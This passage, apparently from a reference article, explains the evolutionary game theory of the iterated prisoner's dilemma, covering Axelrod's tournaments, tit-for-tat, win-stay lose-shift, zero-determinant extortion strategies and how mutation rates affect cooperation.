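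The choice of the Moran process over other update rules matters less. In a pairwise comparison process, an individual compares its payoff with that of a random role model and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the role model's payoff advantage. The ratio of the probability that a strategy loses an individual to the probability that it gains one is the same as in the Moran process above, so the fixation probabilities are identical. Traulsen and Hauert report that a wide range of other processes also give the same results under weak selection. All of these results are for well-mixed populations, and fixation on networks depends much more on the update rule.

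### Why drift does not help unconditional cooperators

Drift helps TFT by carrying it past the frequency above which selection favours it. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) have no such threshold, because in a well-mixed population they earn less than defectors at every frequency. Every ratio rᵢ is therefore above 1, and the formula gives a fixation probability below 1/N. Taylor and colleagues proved that this holds for any strategy at a disadvantage at every frequency, whatever the population size and selection strength.

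In the ten-round game with N = 100 and β = 0.01, an ALLC player averages 10.3 points less than a defector at every frequency. Selection therefore makes a single ALLC mutant less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, though it still does so by luck about four times in a million. Even if chance raised the number of ALLC players to 50, they would take over only 0.6% of the time, while 50 TFT players would do so about 95% of the time.

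### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Once TFT has taken over, defectors rarely displace it. In the same example, an ALLD mutant has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of doing so. If these were the only two strategies and mutation were rare, the population would consist of TFT players more than 99.9% of the time. Adding ALLC makes TFT less secure, because ALLC can replace TFT and ALLD can then replace ALLC.

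Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, analysed ALLC, ALLD and TFT together, subtracting a small amount from TFT's payoff for its complexity. ALLC then does slightly better than TFT, and ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. Without chance, a population would be expected to settle at ALLD, but they found that a finite population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, and that the share of time spent at TFT can approach 100%.

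The calculation is simple if mutation is rare. Each mutant's descendants then die out or take over before the next mutant appears, so the population almost always consists of a single strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that the long-run shares of time follow from the fixation probabilities for each pair of strategies. With N = 100, β = 0.01, ten rounds per match and a complexity cost of 0.1 points per match, they are:

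| Current strategy | Most likely successor | Successor's fixation probability | Share of time at current strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 2.6% | 25% |
| TFT | ALLC | 1.1% | 68% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 9.8% | 7% |

The population spends most of its time at TFT because TFT is the hardest of the three strategies to replace. ALLC's advantage over TFT is so small that ALLC spreads almost entirely by drift, whereas selection helps TFT replace ALLD. Larger populations and longer matches increase this difference. With 1,000 individuals and 100 rounds per match, TFT's share of the time rises to about 94%. A higher complexity cost reduces this share. In the original population of 100, a cost of 1 point per match lowers it from 68% to 54%.

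Very weak selection is also less favourable to TFT. The 2010 review by Nowak and colleagues gives a rule for comparing any number of strategies when selection is weak, mutation is rare and the population is large. The rule adds a strategy's payoffs against itself and a rival, subtracts the rival's payoffs against the strategy and against itself, and sums the results over all rivals. With no complexity cost, the totals are 2n − 4 for TFT, 4 for ALLD and −2n for ALLC. TFT is therefore more common than ALLD only if matches last more than four rounds on average, compared with two rounds when ALLC is absent.

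### How mutation and errors change the cycle

When mutation is rare, ALLC usually replaces TFT completely before any defector appears, so occasional defectors cannot help preserve TFT as they do in the replicator dynamics. The mutation rate therefore affects the level of cooperation. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) studies this effect with simulations.

The outcome also depends on which mutants arise. The standard calculation assumes a mutant is equally likely to adopt any of the other strategies. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped this assumption for the repeated game and found that reasonable alternatives led to less cooperation. For instance, a strategy that responds to its partner may be harder to acquire. If only 10% of the mutants arising among defectors in the example above play TFT, instead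 of 50%, TFT's share of time falls from 68% to 34%, and ALLD's rises from 25% to 62%.

Errors can remove TFT's advantage. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) studied infinitely repeated games in which players occasionally make the wrong move. Retaliation after mistakes halves what two TFT players earn. If TFT and ALLD are the only strategies, a large population still spends almost all its time at TFT. When ALLC is added, it spends almost all its time at ALLD. ALLC earns about twice as much as TFT, so it no longer needs drift to replace TFT, and defectors soon replace ALLC. The chance of leaving ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

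*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same sequence in a population of 100. A TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with probability 0.013, just above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant, but ALLC then easily invades TFT.

Adding a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), changes the outcome again. WSLS corrects mistakes and exploits ALLC, so ALLC cannot drift in. Against ALLD, however, it cooperates in every second round. If WSLS and ALLD are the only strategies and selection is weak, WSLS prevails when b is more than 3c. With TFT and ALLC also present, b only has to exceed 2c. TFT quickly breaks up a population of defectors, and WSLS then replaces TFT, which is why the 2007 paper describes TFT as a catalyst for cooperation.

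The same paper calculated the long-run share of time that a population of 10,000 individuals spends at each strategy, with c = 1. At b = 3, the population was at WSLS nearly all the time. At b = 2, it was at ALLD 92% of the time. Adding a generous version of TFT that forgives one defection in ten reduced ALLD's share to 30%, and the generous strategy had 67%. When the generous strategy forgave half of all defections, ALLD's share was 89%.

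The choice of strategies can therefore determine whether a model predicts cooperation or defection. The first principle proposed in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* is that a model's strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. The set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT violates this principle because only TFT requires memory.

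## Computer tournaments between strategies

In a computer tournament, people submit strategies as programs, the programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and the organiser ranks them by score. Robert Axelrod organised the first in 1979. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) argued that existing research gave players little help in deciding how to act.

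### Axelrod's two tournaments

Specialists in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology submitted fourteen programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 600 points each and two that always defected earned 200. A program's final score was its average over these 15 matches.

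Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat (TFT), which won with 504 points. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except in some cases during the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, largely because they earned about 600 against each other. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

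Axelrod then sent out the results and invited entries for a second tournament, this time also from readers of computer hobby magazines. The field grew to 63 programs, including RANDOM. To stop players from planning a defection in the last round, Axelrod did not tell them how long matches would last. Every pair played five matches, which averaged 151 rounds.

TFT narrowly won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving program code and reran the contest 25,000 times. TFT averaged 2.878 points per round, and the runner-up, a program by Otto Borufsen, averaged 2.861.

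Axelrod also used the second tournament's entries in a simulation, which Tesfatsion (2003) calls the ecological tournament in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. All programs started with equal shares of a population, and each program's share then grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mix. TFT became the most common program. One entry that exploited weak opponents spread at first, then died out after those opponents disappeared. When other researchers repeated the simulation with infinitely long matches, TFT was again the most common, but other strategies also survived.

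### How TFT wins without beating anyone

TFT cannot outscore the program it is playing. An opponent that defects while TFT cooperates goes 5 points ahead. TFT then defects until the opponent cooperates again, and in that round TFT gains 5 points and the opponent none, which levels the scores. Every match therefore ends in a draw or with TFT exactly 5 points behind.

Such narrow defeats carry no extra penalty in a tournament scored by total points. Over 200 rounds, an unconditional defector (ALLD) beats TFT by 204 points to 199, but two TFT players earn 600 each. TFT won the tournament by scoring well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs won individual matches but earned few points from them.

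Axelrod credited TFT's success to four properties:

- It is nice, so it never starts a conflict.
- It is provocable: it answers a defection at once, so exploiting it does not pay.
- It is forgiving, and returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does.
- It is clear, so an opponent can work out that cooperation is the best reply.

The program DOWNING shows why the last property could matter. It estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, and defected if its moves seemed to make no difference. Its initial assumptions made it defect in the first two rounds, which started lasting conflicts with many opponents. Because TFT replied consistently, DOWNING learned to cooperate with it, and TFT earned 597 points from the match. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program did equally well, but the other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309.

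### What a single mistake does

Axelrod's programs always made the moves they intended. Suppose instead that two TFT players are cooperating and one of them defects by mistake in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D |
| **Player 2** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 4, player 2 copies the mistaken defection while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

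Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, cooperation resumes, but if the player about to cooperate defects, both defect until the next mistake. In a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare mistakes are, and the average score falls to 2.25 points per round. With a 1% chance of error per move, the two players make four mistakes on average in a 200-round match.

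Something similar happened in the first tournament, where Johann Joss had entered a version of TFT that occasionally defected after the opponent cooperated. Its match against TFT ended 230 to 225, not far above the 200 points that constant mutual defection would have given each player. Strategies that sometimes leave a defection unpunished can escape the cycle of retaliation.

### How much depended on the design

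In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament's scores and argued that TFT's success depended on the tournament's format, scoring and payoffs. They questioned whether TFT's victories reveal much about good play in general. The lead author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TFT.

The choice of entrants also affected the results. Axelrod called two low-ranking programs, DOWNING and one by James Graaskamp, "kingmakers", because results against them largely determined the order of the nice programs. In the published scores, removing these two programs lowers TFT's average from 504 to 490 and drops it to eighth place, behind every other nice program. TFT had done poorly against RANDOM, for example, earning 441 points, while a program that never forgave a defection earned 598.

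To test the format, Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30% of the time and TFT 11%. This is weaker evidence against TFT than it looks, because most finals were between nice programs, which earned close to 600 points against each other, so a few points decided the winner. The two most successful programs gained those points by defecting at the end of a match, which was possible only because they knew its length. Nice programs won 99.7% of these contests, so the advantage of niceness did not depend on the format.

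Changing the scoring has a more drastic effect. Ranking programs by the number of opponents they beat puts TFT last, since it beats none. Rapoport and colleagues point out that many sports rank competitors this way. Total points are usually a better measure for studying evolution, though, because reproduction in the standard models depends on a strategy's own average payoff.

They conjectured that the payoffs could affect which strategy wins. With T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, for example, TFT could finish a match 400 points behind its opponent, twice what it would earn from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. They did not run a tournament with these payoffs, but they cited simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

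Reconstructions of the original contests show that chance also affected the results. In a version of the first tournament rebuilt from the published descriptions on the blog Un peu de math, a program by Bernard Grofman won instead of TFT. The second tournament is better preserved. TFT won 63% of the reruns by Knight and colleagues, and Borufsen's program won 31%. Axelrod ran only one version, so Borufsen's program could have won with a different set of random numbers.

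Knight and colleagues also added between one and four newer strategies to the second tournament, trying every combination from a pool of 209. TFT still won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments. This may not show that TFT is very robust, because most of its opponents were still the original entries. The original entrants had seen TFT win the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When all 209 newer strategies took part, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place. In a blog post about the study, Vincent Knight (2025) concluded that it is a mistake to generalise from the second tournament.

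The 2004 anniversary tournament allowed multiple submissions, and a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that these programs colluded to raise one member's score, and that three of them took the top places.

### Larger tournaments, with and without errors

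Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, has made it possible to run tournaments with many more entrants. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) used it to run a tournament between 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated the tournament 50,000 times. TFT never won. The top 11 strategies all came from automated training, in which an algorithm varied a strategy's rules over many generations and kept the versions that scored best.

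The winner chose its moves from a table of 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. Like the other leading strategies, it never defected first. It cooperated with strong opponents and took advantage of weak ones. Researchers had trained the leading strategies against many of the same opponents they met in the tournament, which partly explains their high ranks.

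Harper and colleagues ran a second tournament in which each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. A strategy called DBS, which builds a model of its opponent and tries to distinguish mistakes from real changes in behaviour, came first in about three quarters of the repetitions. It averaged 2.57 points per round, compared with 2.96 for the winner of the tournament without errors.

Even in a large tournament, the results may depend on which strategies entered. For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) therefore drew 11,400 random fields from a collection of 195 strategies, ranging in size from three strategies to all 195. Each field played four tournaments: one of fixed length, one with errors, one with a random ending, and one with both errors and a random ending. No strategy did well in all four types. In the fixed-length tournaments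 without errors, about a third of the field typically finished ahead of TFT.

### Which of Axelrod's properties survive

Axelrod later advised players not to be the first to defect, to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, not to be envious, and not to be too clever. This advice overlaps with the four properties he saw in TFT. Glynatsi and colleagues compared it with the behaviour of successful strategies, mainly in tournaments with at most a 10% chance of error or of ending after each round.

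Nice strategies survive when matches are long or free of errors, but defectors do better in short matches. Glynatsi and Knight found that strategies which mostly defect dominated once the chance of ending reached about 10% per round (w of about 0.9). In theory, TFT resists defectors at these payoffs if w is at least 2/3, but that condition applies to a population in which everyone else plays TFT, and a random field contains many strategies that a defector can exploit.

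The advice to **be provocable** also still holds, especially in short matches. Glynatsi and colleagues recommend more generosity when there are errors, meaning a greater willingness to cooperate straight after the opponent defects. Their evidence is mixed. Tournament winners were more generous when there were errors, but across the whole field, generous strategies still ranked slightly worse than others.

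This study did not test forgiveness in Axelrod's sense, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating, because the data did not include the sequences of moves needed to measure it.

The advice not to be envious does not hold in general. Many winners tried to earn more than some of their opponents, but strategies that tried to exploit everyone did badly because they could not settle into cooperation with strong opponents.

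The advice **not to be too clever** fails most plainly, since complex strategies took most of the top places. Their success also weakens the case for clarity, which helps a strategy only if its opponents try to work out how it behaves. DOWNING did this, but many programs do not.

Glynatsi and colleagues add their own recommendation to adapt to the other entrants. In most types of tournament, winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant. TFT does this automatically by copying its opponents, which may help explain its early success. But copying can lower its score when there are errors. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to Axelrod's second tournament, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. TFT cooperated 70% of the time and finished outside the top ten, while the winner cooperated 61%.

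### Fixed fields and evolving populations

A tournament measures how well a strategy does against a particular set of opponents, each usually entered once. In an evolving population, successful strategies become more common, so they increasingly meet copies of themselves, and mutation keeps introducing new rivals. Runestone Academy's *Conclusions* notes that people designed the strategies in Axelrod's contests and that their proportions stayed fixed, which left open whether a strategy like TFT could evolve.

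The ecological tournament let the proportions of strategies change, but no new strategies could appear. That restriction protected TFT from the cycle in which unconditional cooperators replace it by drift and defectors then replace the cooperators.

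## Simulated evolution when players make errors

In simulated evolution, random mutation introduces new strategies, and the successful ones spread. Most of these simulations also let players make mistakes, which allows strategies more forgiving than tit-for-tat (TFT) to succeed.

### Memory-one strategies

A simulation has to limit which strategies can arise. The usual choice is the set of memory-one strategies, which respond only to the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p₁ to p₄, one for each outcome of that round. In this table, the first letter of an outcome is the player's own move and the second is the other player's:

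| Strategy | After CC (p₁) | After CD (p₂) | After DC (p₃) | After DD (p₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of these except WSLS are reactive strategies, meaning that they depend only on the other player's last move.

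Suppose player 1 uses the probabilities p and player 2 uses q. If player 1 has just cooperated and player 2 has just defected, player 1 cooperates in the next round with probability p₂. For player 2 the same round was DC, so player 2 cooperates with probability q₃. The probability that both cooperate is therefore p₂q₃. The four-by-four matrix M contains a similar product for each pairing of one round's outcome with the next. The match is then a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

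If each player reverses an intended move with a small probability ε, no outcome is ever impossible. Over a long match, the shares of rounds spent in the four outcomes settle at fixed values v₁ to v₄, whatever happened in the first round. This stationary distribution is the solution of v = vM whose entries add up to 1. Player 1's average payoff per round is

v₁R + v₂S + v₃T + v₄P.

With ε = 1%, for example, two WSLS players both cooperate in 96% of rounds, both defect in 2%, and make different moves in the remaining 2%. Most of the simulations below use these long-run averages, which effectively treats matches as never ending.

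### From TFT to generous tit-for-tat

GTFT always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with probability g. If g = 1/3, a single mistake between two GTFT players leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate, the average payoffs per round to the player choosing the row are:

| | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
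| **ALLD** | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| **TFT** | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| **GTFT** | −0.31 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

GTFT does badly among defectors because it keeps forgiving them. In a well-mixed population, it increases relative to ALLD only once it makes up about 27% of the players, whereas TFT needs to make up only about 1%. But when TFT is common, a rare GTFT player earns 1.88 points per round, while the TFT players earn 1.00.

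Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of reactive strategies in 1992. As Hilbe and colleagues describe the results, evolution often led from ALLD to TFT, which then allowed GTFT to evolve and replace it.

There is a limit to how generous GTFT can be. If errors are negligible and the opponent cooperates in a share x of rounds, GTFT cooperates in a share g + (1 − g)x. The opponent's average payoff is then

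bg + x(b(1 − g) − c).

Cooperating more pays for the opponent only if b(1 − g) exceeds c, or

g < 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit on forgiveness is 2/3, and at that level every opponent earns b − c per round whatever it does. With b = 2 the limit falls to 1/2, which explains why a version of TFT that forgave half of all defections gave so little protection against ALLD in the 2007 model by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak.

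GTFT does not end the cycles of cooperation and defection. With the payoffs above, an ALLC mutant among GTFT players earns 1.96 points per round, about the same as they do, so ALLC can spread and defectors can then invade.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund let all memory-one strategies compete, and evolution often led to WSLS instead. A WSLS player repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. Suppose two WSLS players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake in round 3:

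| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | C | C | **D** | D | C | C |
| **Player 2** | C | C | C | D | C | C |

In round 3 player 1 earns T and player 2 earns S, so player 1 stays with defection and player 2 switches to it. Both then earn P in round 4 and switch back to cooperation, so one mistake leads to a single round of mutual defection.

WSLS also resists ALLC. When a WSLS player defects against ALLC by mistake, it earns T and keeps defecting until the next mistake. With b = 3, c = 1 and rare errors, WSLS averages 2.5 points per round in such a match and ALLC 0.5. An ALLC mutant in a WSLS population therefore earns much less than the residents, who earn about 2. According to Hilbe and colleagues, WSLS is the only memory-one strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation, retaliates against a defection for at least one round, and restores cooperation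 after at most one round of mutual defection.

Its weakness is against persistent defectors. WSLS cooperates with ALLD in every second round, so ALLD earns b/2 on average. WSLS players earn b − c with each other, and ALLD cannot invade if

b − c ≥ b/2, or b ≥ 2c.

Simulations of rare mutation in a population of 100 show how much this threshold matters. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek and colleagues simulated all 16 memory-one strategies whose probabilities are 0 or 1, with a 1% error rate. The share of time the population spent at WSLS fell from 26% at c/b = 0.2 to 8% at c/b = 0.6, while the share at ALLD rose from 11% to 27%. With stronger selection and low costs, the share at WSLS reached almost 100%.

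The same paper found that when costs are low, probabilistic strategies increase cooperation among reactive players, because these strategies include GTFT. They reduce cooperation among memory-one players, because many mutants only approximate WSLS. If two such players resume cooperation after mutual defection with probability 1/2 instead of 1, they take six rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation instead of one. When costs are high, probabilistic strategies can instead increase cooperation among memory-one players.

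### Zero-determinant strategies

Researchers had studied memory-one strategies for more than twenty years when Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a class that almost everyone had missed. With such a strategy, player X can force the two players' average scores to satisfy a linear relation,

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

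whatever player Y does. Press and Dyson derived this from a matrix whose determinant the strategy sets to zero, so they called these strategies zero-determinant.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, define the change after each round as X's probability of cooperating in the next round minus X's last move. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. If X makes the change after each outcome proportional to some linear combination of the two players' payoffs, that combination must also average zero.

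Their example of extortion uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0):

| Last round (X, Y) | X's chance of cooperating | Change from X's last move | (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is always 1/26 of the number in the last column. Since the changes average zero, so do those numbers, and therefore

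s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1).

X's gain over the payoff for mutual defection is three times Y's. If Y always defects, both players earn 1. Y does best by always cooperating, which earns Y 1.91 points per round and X 3.73. The larger the multiple X demands, the closer Y's best score gets to 1 and the less reason Y has to cooperate.

TFT is the special case in which the multiple is 1. Other zero-determinant strategies fix Y's score at a chosen value from P to R, however Y plays. GTFT with g = 1 − c/b is one of them, since it gives every opponent a score of b − c. Y cannot avoid these constraints by remembering more rounds than X, because Press and Dyson proved that for any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy with X's memory length would produce the same scores.

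Press and Dyson also simulated a player Y who repeatedly made small changes that raised Y's own score, while X used a fixed strategy that demanded five times Y's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff. In every run Y ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to X's 3.94. The "evolutionary opponent" in their paper's title is a single player who adapts to an opponent that never changes, whereas in an evolving population extortioners also have to play each other.

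### Why extortion fails in large populations

An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two extortioners soon defect permanently. With the strategy above, and no errors, the payoffs against WSLS are:

| | Against extortioner | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.36 |
| **WSLS** | 1.45 | 3 |

WSLS loses every match with an extortioner, but it earns more overall both when extortioners are common (1.45 against 1) and when they are rare (3 against 2.36), so it takes over any large population. Extortioners have the advantage only in populations of two or three, because most or all matches there are between an extortioner and a WSLS player.

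Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, made this argument in general form and tested a related case by simulation. They used a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points per round. It beats WSLS by 2.45 to 2, but two players using it also hold each other to 2. Two WSLS players earn 3 each. In a simulated population of 1,024, WSLS drove the zero-determinant strategy towards extinction. When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate, populations that started with the zero-determinant strategy evolved towards a generous cooperator.

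Zero-determinant players could avoid this problem by recognising each other and cooperating. In Adami and Hintze's calculation, players with this ability outcompete ALLD if they make up more than 20% of the initial population. Adami and Hintze expect any advantage to be brief, because opponents can evolve to imitate the signal these players use to recognise each other, or to recognise their own kind.

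Extortion may still help cooperation get started. An extortioner earns the same as ALLD in a population of defectors, so it can enter by neutral drift, and more cooperative strategies can then replace it. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, therefore describes extortion as a catalyst for cooperation but not an outcome of evolution. The paper makes an exception for interactions between two species, such as a host and the microbes living inside it. If the host evolves much more slowly than the microbes, the situation resembles the one Press and Dyson simulated.

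Another group of zero-determinant strategies does much better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous versions, which in the donation game enforce

(b − c) − s_Y = χ[(b − c) − s_X], with χ between 0 and 1.

Both players earn b − c if they cooperate fully. If they cooperate less, the generous player X loses more than Y does. For example, if χ = 0.6, Y loses 0.6 points for every point that X loses.

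When this generous player meets an extortioner who claims three times its opponent's payoff, with b = 3 and c = 1, only one pair of payoffs satisfies both players' linear relations. The extortioner earns 1 point per round and the generous player earns 1/3. But generous players earn 2 with each other, while extortioners earn 0 with each other, so generous players do better on average in a large population, whatever the proportions of the two types.

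Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N, the value for a neutral mutant. They proved that, under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every other strategy if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

For N = 100 the minimum is 0.51, so a robust strategy can lose almost twice as much as its opponent. For N = 3 the minimum is 0.8, which allows much less generosity.

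Stewart and Plotkin ran simulations with b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, in which populations restricted to zero-determinant strategies evolved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous ones as expected by chance. Selection also strongly favoured strategies near WSLS, although WSLS itself is not robust under weak selection, and Stewart and Plotkin constructed a strategy that can replace it.

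### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues use these results to sort the successful strategies into two types. A partner cooperates fully with its own kind, and no opponent can earn more than R against it. A rival never earns less than its opponent. When matches are long and the benefit of cooperation is large enough, TFT, GTFT and WSLS are partners, ALLD and extortioners are rivals, and ALLC is neither.

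The mathematician Ethan Akin first worked out which memory-one strategies are partners. In the infinitely repeated donation game without errors, the conditions are

p₁ = 1, p₂ ≤ 1 − (c/b)p₃ and p₂ ≤ 1 − (c/(b − c))p₄.

The inequalities limit how readily a player may cooperate after being exploited. For GTFT both reduce to g ≤ 1 − c/b, and for WSLS they require b ≥ 2c.

If matches have a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never defect first, but a rival must never cooperate first, because its opponent could defect in that round and the match might then end. TFT is both only in the limit of infinitely long matches, where a single round doesn't affect the average payoff.

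Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations that each introduced ten million mutants. Very few strategies are exactly partners or rivals, but the populations spent a disproportionate amount of time close to these strategies. Partners did best when the benefit of cooperation was high, the population was large and errors were rare, while rivals did best in small populations and short matches. In a small population, lowering a competitor's payoff can be as useful as raising one's own, which also explains why extortion survives there.

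### How mutation raises cooperation

Many of these simulations assume that mutation is rare. Cooperation among memory-one strategies is then uncommon once c/b exceeds 1/2. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that more frequent mutation can produce high cooperation even when c/b is well above 1/2.

The simulations used populations of 100 or 200 players, in which everyone played everyone else. In each generation, every player adopted a random strategy with probability u. Otherwise, the player compared payoffs with a random member of the population and was more likely to copy that member's strategy if it was more successful. For populations of 100, the best values of u were 1–3% for reactive strategies and 3–5% for memory-one strategies.

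When the mutation rate u is 1, all choices are random and players with reactive strategies cooperate half the time. As u decreases, selection first favours ALLD, which does well in this random mixture, and cooperation drops almost to zero. Cooperation jumps to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 10% and collapses again at around 0.01%.

Tkadlec and colleagues explained this pattern with a smaller model containing only ALLD, ALLC and a version of GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. At c/b = 0.7, this GTFT gains on ALLD only when it makes up more than about 26% of the population. Mutation keeps adding GTFT players, so they reach this share more often than a single mutant's descendants would. Once GTFT is common, mutation also adds defectors, which stop ALLC from spreading by drift, just as occasional defectors protect TFT in the replicator dynamics.

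With mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, the population of 100 cooperated about 90% of the time. Below 0.4%, almost everyone played ALLD. To test the role of ALLC, the researchers replaced it with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation then remained high even when mutation was rare, so drift towards ALLC had ended cooperation in the original simulations.

Whether such high rates are realistic depends on what mutation represents. A genetic mutation that replaces a whole strategy in 1% of offspring would be unusual. Among people, mutation represents trying a new behavior, and Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people do this far more often than rare-mutation models allow.

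### Large populations with frequent mutation

For payoffs that are very unfavourable to cooperation, a population of 100 is too small. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000. To make this feasible, each player chose one partner per generation instead of playing everyone, and so took part in two matches on average. Players then updated their strategies much as in the 2023 model.

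With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, memory-one strategies reached the maximum average payoff in all the repeated prisoner's dilemmas on Nowak's grid of payoffs. With 100 players, payoffs stayed low in many of these games. In one comparison, strategies remembered two rounds and the cost of cooperating was about 95% of the benefit. The median payoff was 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. In the donation game, these percentages are also the rates of cooperation.

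Nowak still found high cooperation when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8%. If b = 1 and c = 0.99, reciprocal cooperation earns each player only 0.01 points per round, while defecting against a cooperator earns a player an extra 0.99. The population size needed for cooperation at these costs varied with the other settings. At c/b = 0.99, one set of simulations produced cooperation with 1,000 players, but another did not with fewer than about 2,500.

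To find out why population size matters, Nowak measured how long populations stayed cooperative or uncooperative at c/b = 0.95. When mutation was rare, periods of defection lasted on the order of 100,000 generations, because TFT-like mutants seldom appeared. At a mutation rate of about 0.5%, they lasted only a few hundred generations. Frequent mutation shortened these periods in both small and large populations.

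The effect of mutation on the length of cooperative periods depended on population size. With 100 players, a higher mutation rate always shortened them. With 1,000, a rate of about 0.03% extended them to around 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times their length when mutation was very rare. Nowak's explanation is that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards ALLC and become too lenient, and that a large population can hold many strategies at once, which slows the drift. Cooperative periods were longest at a much lower mutation rate than the one at which periods of defection were shortest, so the high level of cooperation at mutation rates near 1% is probably due in large part to the rapid escape from defection.

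The results also depend on how mutants arise. For each of a mutant's probabilities, Nowak chose a value close to 0 a third of the time, a value close to 1 a third of the time, and a random value in between otherwise. Strategies such as TFT and WSLS have probabilities close to 0 or 1, so this procedure finds them quickly. When Nowak drew all values uniformly, far fewer games reached the maximum payoff. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a similar effect under rare mutation. Favouring extreme probabilities raised cooperation only slightly with a 1% error rate, but much more with a 0.01% error rate.

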